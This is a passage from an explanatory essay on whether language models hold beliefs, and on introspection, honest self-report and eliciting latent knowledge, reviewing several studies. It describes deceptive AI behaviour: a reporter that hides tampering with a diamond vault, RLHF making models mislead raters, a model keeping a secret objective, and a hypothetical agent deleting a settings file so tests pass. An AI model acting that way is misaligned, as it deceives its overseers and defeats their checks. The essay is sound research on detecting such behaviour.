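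Claude's account of its earlier intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the visible text, which is a kind of access to a past state. But the planted state led Claude to accept a word it had not chosen, and the reason it gave was made up, so an account that draws on a model's internal states can still be wrong.

### The case against introspection

Even if a report depends on an internal state, it may be no better than an outsider's guess. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Their experiments concerned temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can seem to report its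 own temperature, and the temperature may even cause the report, because a high temperature produces erratic text from which the model can infer the setting. But anyone else could make the same inference from that text.

Concept injection does better by this standard, since Opus 4.1 had to report the thought before its text revealed the concept, but whether the result holds up is an open question. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of research on concept injection and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. It examined how the models' accuracy related to their tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how far explanations without introspection could account for the results. Shiller had also inspired a control experiment that Lindsey added earlier.

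Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. This generally weakens the case that models introspect, although Shiller thinks it is too early for a definite answer. The argument assumes that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection, so we should prefer an explanation without it when that explanation fits the results equally well. Someone who thought introspection would help a model predict text might be more willing to accept it as an explanation.

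The review leaves open whether the most capable closed models are different. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject vectors into Claude, so Shiller could not directly check the most plausible candidates for introspection. Shiller argues that other explanations can account for similar behaviour in open models, so it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

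In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that a model can describe and reason with a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If they are right, a model could report some of its states accurately and have no access to the rest. Even an honest model's self-reports would then omit a belief that affected its behaviour only through automatic processing.

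Even on the most favourable reading, Lindsey's experiments don't show that a model can detect one of its beliefs by introspection. Lindsey injected concepts such as "dust" and "justice", not propositions such as "there is dust on the table". An active concept is not a belief, as Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" showed, and Lindsey leaves open whether the method would work with whole propositions.

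### The reasons models give

Models often have to explain their decisions, and these explanations are reports about themselves. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared such explanations with patterns in the models' choices. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and name the attribute that mattered most. The drugs, for example, were low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients would take them). Neither option was better in every respect.

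For each model and type of decision, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices in 400 problems:

logit Pr(A) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄

where Pr(A) is the probability of choosing option A. Each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and is negative if A is worse. Each *β* is the weight that the model's choices seem to give that attribute.

Suppose drug A is one level better than B on efficacy, two levels better on adherence, one level worse on safety and equal on durability. If the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.5 for adherence and 1 for safety, and *β*₀ is 0, then efficacy contributes 1.5, adherence 1 and safety −1. The total is 1.5, so the model should choose A about 82% of the time, and efficacy is the main reason. If it chooses A but gives "Adherence" as its reason, that doesn't match the main reason calculated from the weights.

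On 100 new problems of each type, the formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices. The attribute a model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time. When the same model was asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was about the same, at 61.3%.

These figures are better than guessing, but by less than they seem. At most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option. So when the formula predicted the choice correctly, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would have matched the formula at least a third of the time. Still, the models were not naming attributes arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models hardly ever gave it as their reason.

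The stated reason differed from the inferred one more often when the two strongest reasons were closer in weight. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where they were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The formula could also be wrong about what drove a choice, so the researchers took 314 cases where the formula picked a different attribute from the one the model named, and removed one attribute at a time from the problem. Removing the formula's pick changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the attribute the model named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore usually the better guide, but the model's stated reason often mattered too.

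For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B, the stated reason matched more often when the model reasoned before answering, in all three types of decision. It matched less often for Ministral-3-14B, but the researchers had to switch to a separately trained version of that model. Reasoning first may help because a model that has weighed the options in writing can find its reason in what it wrote.

Lindsey describes a study with more encouraging results. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. So models can have some access to what drives their decisions, although they often named the wrong reason in Freedman and Toni's experiments.

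### Sounding bold and acting bold

A model that calls itself cautious in a questionnaire and then takes risks in a gambling game may be responding to the difference between the two prompts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making the same change to the model's activations in both settings. If a model's answers about risk and its behaviour come from one underlying attitude, steering that attitude should change both.

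The researchers tested four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on two games and two questionnaires. In one game, the model decided how many cards to turn over for reward at the risk of a loss. In the other, it decided how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. One questionnaire asked about willingness to take risks and the other about personality in general. The researchers built steering vectors in several ways and compared their effects with those of random vectors. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors.

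Vectors built from descriptions of personality, such as a person who "seeks thrills and adventure", changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding combinations for the games. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games had a large effect on behaviour in all 16 combinations, but only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

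Vectors built from instructions, such as one to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both. But much of their effect on behaviour seemed to come from cues about quantity, such as a cue to choose larger numbers. When the researchers removed these and other shortcuts from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

The researchers then combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-reports. When both pointed towards risk or both towards caution, the model's behaviour and self-reports shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, behaviour and self-reports shifted in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks.

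This shows that self-reports and behaviour can diverge inside a model, not that they usually do. A behaviour vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect when the researchers tried it in the other, so it seems to capture how the model plays a particular game more than a general taste for risk. If these models have no general attitude to risk, the questionnaires were about something that doesn't exist, and a mismatch between answers and behaviour doesn't show that the models lack access to an attitude they have.

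Training may also create a link that is weak to begin with. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

### Do these results apply to beliefs about plain facts?

A model can judge whether a patient is likely to have kidney disease by reasoning about the patient, but it can't work out why it chose a drug, or how bold it is, by reasoning about the drug or about risk. The failures that Freedman and Toni and Kocielnik and colleagues found are therefore not evidence that models misreport their beliefs about plain facts. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. There is more reason to worry about weaker models. Freedman and Toni cite earlier work of their own which suggests that models cannot report credences that obey the basic rules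 of probability.

The steering study does raise one concern about factual beliefs. If separate internal states can produce a model's words and its actions, its words and actions may agree in every test and still conflict later. Researchers could check for this with a similar method, building one vector from a model's statements that a file exists and another from its decisions to open the file, then testing whether each vector changes both the statements and the decisions. If each did, that would be some evidence that a single state produces both.

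Whether a scenario is a test is also a fact about the world, and a model can consider it without examining itself. But a model's belief about this is especially hard to learn by asking. Ren and colleagues' approach needs a neutral setting in which the model has no reason to mislead, and a model that suspects a test may suspect that the neutral question is part of it. The question may also give the model the idea that it is being tested. If a tester waits until the end to ask what the model thought earlier, the model has to report a past state, and Lindsey's experiment with "bread" shows how such a report can go wrong.

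## Can training on answers alone make a model report what it believes?

If a model's reports are unreliable, its developers could try to train it to give honest ones. They would ask it questions, reward the right answers, and hope that it stayed honest on questions whose answers they couldn't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained how this could go wrong. Latent knowledge is what a model has learned about facts that its developers cannot observe, and researchers often call the problem of eliciting it ELK.

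### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Some of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. People would rate that video as highly as one in which the diamond was actually safe.

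The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that video. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that can use the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell for certain what happened, and then use it on the complicated ones.

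At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into words. A human simulator gives the answer it predicts a person watching the video would give. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a plan involves hidden tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. Christiano and colleagues thought it was "not obvious" which one training would produce. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would have an advantage because it would copy them.

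Developers could try to fix this by adding training cases in which appearances mislead but they know the truth. For example, someone could tamper with the camera without a viewer noticing, then supply the right answer. A reporter that imitated the viewer would get these cases wrong, but one that imitated a much more careful person, who checks for every trick a human could devise, would get them right. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

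Christiano and colleagues rejected a training method as soon as they could describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. The failures they list are therefore evidence that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they would usually fail. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case.

### Who can observe what

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for chance events, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides.

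The main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. In the diagram of this example, arrows run from sunshine to temperature, rainfall and wind, because sunshine affects all three. Arrows also run from these three measurements to the AI's answer, because the AI can see them. A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they decide, and latent otherwise. Nobody in the example measures sunshine, so it is latent for both the AI and its developers. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward, because the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on something they don't observe.

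People can know a lot about latent variables. Astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Likewise, an AI may have the same report as its developers and infer something from it that they cannot.

A broken instrument or a move to a hotter country would change the probabilities in the diagram. Friedl and colleagues call such a change a distributional shift. They define an agent by what it would do under every possible shift. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under all of them, and robustly capable *on* a set of circumstances if it does so in those circumstances.

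### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess. More exactly, the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every possible value *y′*

where *o* is what the agent observes and Pr is the agent's own credence, which may be mistaken.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but false. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct report, is also honest but not truthful. The definition doesn't require agents to say how sure they are. Someone with credence 0.4 in sunshine and 0.6 in cloud answers honestly by saying "It's cloudy".

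### The weather reporter in numbers

Suppose 40% of days are sunny and the rest are cloudy. (The numbers here are invented.) During training, the thermometer reads "warm" on every sunny day and "cool" on every cloudy one. The developers can't see the sky, so they use the thermometer to judge whether it is sunny, and they reward the AI when its answer matches their verdict. Their verdict is always correct during training.

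Later, the thermometer jams at "warm". The report includes an error code, which the AI understands because it has read the manufacturer's manual. The developers have never seen the code and ignore it. The AI now knows that the reading is uninformative, so its credence in sunshine goes back to 0.4.

| | Training, "warm" | Training, "cool" | Thermometer jammed at "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's credence in sunshine | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
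| Developers' verdict | Sunny | Cloudy | Sunny |
| Honest reporter's answer | Sunny | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| Simulator's answer | Sunny | Cloudy | Sunny |

Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest reporter an evaluation simulator, because whatever judges the answers need not be a person. In training, the simulator and the honest reporter both get the full reward every day. Over 100 days with a jammed thermometer, the honest reporter is right on about 60 and the simulator on about 40. On those 40 days, the simulator's answer is true but not honest, because the AI thinks cloud is more likely.

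If the developers went on giving rewards after the thermometer jammed, they would reward the simulator every time and the honest reporter never.

### The theorem and its proof

The impossibility theorem concerns a training strategy that rewards an agent for matching the evaluator's best guess. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training circumstances but makes some in at least one other set of circumstances. A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

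The proof runs as follows:

1. Consider two goals. The truth goal pays 1 for the answer that is most probably true, given what the agent observes, and 0 for any other answer. The approval goal pays 1 for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 for any other.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
3. In some other circumstances the evaluator is wrong. There, an answer that earns 1 under one goal earns 0 under the other.
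4. Imagine an agent that pursues the approval goal perfectly in all circumstances. By step 2, it is robustly capable in training.
5. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, so it may produce this one. By step 3, this agent is sometimes dishonest.

The proof is sound, but it relies mostly on the premise that the strategy is indifferent. Beyond the vault story, the proof shows that both reporters always exist under these assumptions, whichever questions the developers choose.

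Friedl and colleagues summarise the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. This follows only if every such strategy is also indifferent. But a training algorithm may be more likely to produce one network than another, even if the two behave identically in training. If researchers discovered that a certain algorithm always produced the direct translator, training with it would no longer count as indifferent, even though the developers rewarded only behaviour. The theorem therefore partly reflects how little anyone knows about how training generalises.

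The two reporters would behave differently in some cases, so even a strict interpretationist can accept that one is honest and the other isn't. Developers cannot rely on seeing the difference because it appears only when the evaluator is wrong.

### When correct feedback does reward honesty

Suppose an infallible checker gives a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in sunshine expects a reward of 0.7 for answering "sunny" and 0.3 for answering "cloudy". It therefore does best by honestly giving the answer it thinks more likely, even if its credence is badly wrong.

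Random mistakes by the checker need not change which answer scores higher. If it gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whatever the weather, "sunny" still scores 0.66 on average and "cloudy" 0.34. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the checker makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, because the highest-scoring answer is sometimes one that the agent doesn't believe.

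Something like this may happen in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. After this training, people who checked the model's answers made more mistakes, and in particular accepted more wrong answers. This fits the theorem about predictable mistakes, although a model can learn to give persuasive wrong answers without disbelieving them.

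The size of the rewards matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a program had a bug. A model could say "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm, or it could say "correct" and get a fixed reward *b* without any check. If a model finds a valid failing input with probability *p* and gets a reward *r* for it, reporting the bug has the higher expected reward when *p* × *r* > *b*. One model found a valid failing input 73.5% of the time before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. In this and two other kinds of task, honesty never collapsed in any run where *p* × *r* was greater than *b*. But when *p* × *r* was three times *b*, the reward for "buggy" was so large that the models gave that answer for about half of the correct programs.

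Friedl and colleagues also show that honest and truthful behaviour are the same when the agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question. They rely on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every shift must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Once the model is accurate enough, the agent's credence in the true answer is above one half, so its best guess is true. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the circumstances and the agent's answers affect nothing else that its reward depends on. A chatbot may not meet the last condition if its reward depends on how a user reacts over a long conversation.

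Even when these conditions hold, they describe only what is rewarded during training. The bets Ramsey and Savage proposed give people a reason to reveal their credences each time they bet. But a model in use normally gets no reward for its answers, so its developers depend on the habits it learned in training.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every question. People who design a test know that it is a test, so they can always give correct feedback on that question. But rewarding a model for correct answers to "Is this a test?" would also train it to recognise tests.

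### How likely is a dishonest reporter?

The impossibility theorem shows that training on answers alone can't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how likely one is. A training process that produced an honest reporter 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

Training that favours simple solutions might favour honesty, because a direct translator may be simpler than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only has to find the relevant facts in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues replied that this depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it represented the vault as a vast number of atoms, the translator would need a long procedure to work out how many people were in the room, while the simulator would be no more complex than before. On this argument, the translator might no longer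 be simpler if models come to represent the world less as people do. They were more hopeful about penalising the reporter for heavy computation, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they couldn't show that this would always favour the translator.

In some experiments, models trained to be honest on one set of questions also became more honest in very different tasks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before the fine-tuning, the model never admitted to having a secret objective when asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always did,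 and when it had no secret objective, it falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of cases.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the model was reporting what it believed or what a fully informed evaluator would conclude. The secret objective was in the model's written instructions, so a model doing either would have disclosed it.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to influence generalisation directly. They trained a model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums, and deliberately rewarded it for agreeing with users who were wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, which said that the evaluator could not be swayed. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions.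 The method failed in three of nine training runs. Where it worked, the model may have been predicting what a strict evaluator would say. That prediction matches the truth for one-digit sums, but it could be false where even a strict evaluator can be wrong, such as about a diamond that nobody can see.

Other results suggest that generalisation is fragile. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles the choice between the two reporters. They showed models correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The labelled examples fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". Models switched back and forth between these rules across snapshots taken during their initial training, although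 their scores on ordinary tests were stable. In a similar test with arithmetic, one model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% over three snapshots.

In these tests the models learned the rule from examples in a prompt, whereas a reporter would learn it through training. But Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in how models generalised after fine-tuning. If honesty also varies this way, developers could infer little from one success about the next model they trained. But they could test several snapshots on surprising truths and keep the best one, which would improve their chances without access to activations.

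### How strong is the case for looking inside?

Friedl and colleagues present their work as a precise statement of the problem and offer no solution. They note that they considered only questions about the values of variables and assumed that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables. An AI with very different concepts might have no belief that matches the question. The practical work they would like to see includes using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback during training.

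The theorem gives some support to this idea. The two reporters behave alike in training but arrive at their answers differently. In the weather example, one uses the AI's credence in sunshine and the other uses a prediction of the developers' verdict. Someone who could tell these apart inside the model would know, before the thermometer jammed, which reporter they had. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that information beyond behaviour "seems necessary" for a guarantee, though they had in mind penalties on a reporter's complexity and computation as well as ways of reading its states.

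Internal states can also keep information that training has removed from a model's answers. Bottman and Oblomkov trained some models to bluff about whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. In one setting where honesty collapsed, a probe they had trained beforehand could still read the right answer from the activations.

But access to internals doesn't solve the problem by itself, because both reporters in the vault already have it. The human simulator uses the part of the predictor that represents the video. A probe trained only on questions that people can answer might also learn to detect what people would conclude. Some researchers have proposed probes that need no human answers, but these can go wrong in a similar way. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of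 probe, along with methods that used only prompts. Some tests added a distraction to maths problems, such as a character who agreed with one of the proposed solutions. Others used politicians' statements, which a method could sort by political leaning instead of by truth. No method was reliable when another feature was more prominent in the model than truth.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for internal evidence when developers cannot check the answers and don't know how their training generalises, but a weak reason to prefer internal methods in general, since nobody has shown that those methods provide the certainty that behavioural training lacks. A reply to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, *two challenges for elk*, discusses the difficulty of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. A capable model might represent both where the diamond is and where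 people will think it is, and a method that reads its internals would have to tell the two apart.

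## What would show that an internal state is a belief?

Suppose researchers examine the AI that guards the diamond and find two patterns in its activations. One tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, and the other tracks whether people watching the video would think it is. Both match the facts in every case the researchers can check, so comparing them with the facts won't show which, if either, is the AI's belief.

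Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for judging whether an internal state is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief. They leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four. If none does, they doubt it would be useful to say that models have beliefs.

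### Why look inside at all?

People work out one another's beliefs without opening any skulls, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't think that belief always requires an internal representation of truth. Their argument is that the usual methods work badly on language models. One of these methods is to pay people for accurate forecasts. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who reports a credence of *x* in a claim receives

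1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false.

Suppose their real credence is 0.7. If they report 0.7, their expected payment is $0.79. Exaggerating to 1 lowers it to $0.70, and hedging at 0.5 lowers it to $0.75. Whatever their credence is, reporting it honestly gives the highest expected payment.

A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would want it. Models also lack the shared evolutionary and cultural history that helps us interpret other people. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that, for representationalists, this "perfect internal access" makes up for the limited behavioural evidence, because learning what each representation does should make it clearer whether models have beliefs.

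Models' behaviour is no longer as limited as this argument assumes. Smolin and Wilder obtained consistent credences from bets that paid nothing. Coding agents now break a goal into steps, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this but still hesitate to infer beliefs and desires from it, because the user sets the agent's goal and each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones.

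Even with "perfect access" to the numbers inside a model, researchers need further work to find out what those numbers do. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote poetry and found that it activated representations of possible rhyming words before it wrote the line leading up to the rhyme. They could not have seen this by looking at a list of activations.

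The best reason to look inside a model is that its behaviour may be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might reject people because of their race and write a respectable justification. An employer who saw only the justification would find it hard to detect the discrimination.

### The four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is that what researchers decode from a state is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers. The idea is that true beliefs help to explain why a model is good at what it does. If we were trying to understand someone who spoke an unknown language, we would start with what they said about the rain, not about monetary policy. A test for a model should likewise use settled facts, such as that Paris is in France. Researchers train a probe on some of these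 facts and test it on others.

However, many other properties coincide with truth when the facts are settled. A state that represented "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to check online" would do very well on the test without being the model's belief. Researchers can't solve this by adding claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreed answer to score the probe against. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They decided against it because it is much harder to test whether a belief is reasonable than whether it is true.

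Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and a paraphrase with the same meaning should get the same reading. The same method should work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". If the readings are credences, they should obey the laws of probability, so a probe that gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation is not measuring a coherent state.

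We can apply this test without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But many states that aren't beliefs are coherent too. Imagine a complete and consistent fantasy world with none of our countries in it. A state that represented "true in that world" would be coherent, although the model might not believe any of it.

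Uniformity requires that the same state, decoded in the same way, represents truth on every subject. Suppose a model stored truth along one line in activation space, but with "true" at one end for sentences about cities and at the other end for sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein would count these as two different codes. Researchers can test for uniformity by training a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about plants. On its own, this criterion excludes very little, because a model could also represent whether a sentence is in English in the same way for every subject.

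A model could also have beliefs without meeting this criterion. It might track the truth using a different mechanism for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and say they require uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers. A lack of uniformity is therefore better evidence that a probe won't work on new subjects than that the model has no beliefs.

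The use criterion requires that the model tends to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it generates text. Researchers test this by changing the state and checking whether the output changes appropriately. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it began to recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief. If it recommended the apple, the change might only have damaged the model.

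The effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals, so it is hard to say in general what change to expect. Some tests of whether a model uses a state are also too easy to pass. For example, researchers may ask a model whether a statement is true, alter the supposed representation of truth, and measure the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". A state that only represented which of those words to write next would pass this test. The umbrella test is better because neither word appears in the answer.

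The criteria exclude much more when applied together. The fantasy world fails on accuracy, and "in English" fails on coherence, because a sentence and its negation can both be in English. But "people would conclude this" does well on accuracy and uniformity, and fairly well on coherence. A model that had learned to please its raters would also use it. The criteria therefore can't distinguish the two patterns in the vault until researchers find cases where they know people are wrong.

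### Believing and imagining

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so being true and useful is not enough. In the paper's example, someone who can't cook is making a mistake if they believe they are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not if they imagine it.

They apply this first to a model trained only to predict text. Its internal states are there to improve its predictions. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the training text better than a true one, the false picture would not be a mistake by the standard of that training. So even an accurate picture of the world would not consist of beliefs. If raters reward truthful answers in later training, that training may select internal states for their truth, and those states could then become beliefs.

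If this is right, nobody could show that a state is a belief from activations alone, because they would also need to know how the model was trained. But the argument may also rule out human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, replying to a similar argument, point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth about some things. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard despite that history, it is not obvious why a text predictor's states could not. Later training might set approval as the standard rather than truth, because raters reward answers that they *think* are true.

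### What a thought log would record

Believing and imagining are different attitudes, but they can have the same content. As the example of "kill" and "humans" showed, finding the concepts doesn't reveal the whole content or the attitude, and Chalmers thinks that most existing methods don't fully identify either. Even when the whole content is known, the attitude can be unclear. A model that represents "members of this group are often denied loans" may have learned a fact about banks, or it may aim to turn those people down.

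Chalmers calls the project of finding both *propositional interpretability*. Some philosophical theories of mental content focus on what causes a state. If a pattern appears when and only when there is a cat in the picture, it probably represents cats. Other theories focus on a state's effects, such as the model talking about cats or looking for them. Probes mainly use evidence about causes. But the belief that a group is denied loans and the aim of denying them loans could both become active when the model reads the same application, so we need evidence about effects to tell them apart.

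The long-term goal is a thought log, which would list a system's propositional attitudes as they change. In the format that Chalmers sketches, part of the log for a coding agent might look like this:

- Goal: the program passes its tests.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): the settings file is causing the failure.
- Judgement (credence 0.6): nobody really uses this program.
- Goal: the settings file is gone.
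- Action: delete the settings file.

Someone who saw only the agent's actions would not know about the third entry, which might explain why it made no backup. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is arguably also disposed to believe endless other things that follow from it, such as that Paris is in France or pigs can fly. A log could instead record only the judgements that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

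The table gives Chalmers's assessment of the methods available in early 2025.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which disrupts a computation and restores parts of it to find where the model stores a fact | Finds facts that affect the output, and helps researchers edit them | Tests one chosen fact at a time, and the edits are fragile |
| Probes | Can detect whole propositions, such as that there is a black piece on a certain square | Need known answers for training, and don't obviously extend to goals |
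| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of features | Find features that nobody thought to look for | Mostly find concepts, not propositions or attitudes |
| The model's written reasoning | Already consists of sentences, and may state goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate, and leaves things out |

The fragility of edits suggests that researchers have changed something narrower than a belief. In one experiment, they altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would probably complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the model did not.

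Probes have become somewhat more flexible. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, trained one probe to detect people's names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every pair. This gets closer to detecting complete propositions, but not attitudes such as belief, since the probes' output might be the same whether Greg was a real person or a character in a novel. Newer tools that translate activations into English can produce whole sentences, but a sentence that names an attitude isn't proof that the model has it.

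### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't identify beliefs even if models have them. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as true for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case, but privately doubt it.

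Suppose a coding agent has a credence of 0.1 that a database is real and not part of a test. Carelessly damaging a real database would be a loss of 100, and taking precautions is a loss of 5. The expected loss from carelessness is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the agent does better to take precautions. It might do this by planning as if the database were real, which would be acceptance without belief. If damaging the database would be a loss of 20 instead, the expected loss from carelessness would be 2, and the agent could stop treating the database as real even though its credence would still be 0.1.

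An acceptance affects what a system does, can concern any subject and has to fit reasonably well with whatever else the system takes for granted. It could therefore do well on several of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. According to Friedman and Duede, a belief differs from an acceptance because it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones doesn't test for either property.

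Friedman and Duede see a similar difficulty with fragmented belief. Some philosophers think a person can have different beliefs in different contexts, much as someone may remember a colleague's name when writing an email and forget it when making introductions. If models are like this, a reading taken in one context would show only one fragment of what they believe. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to start by observing what a system does across many situations.

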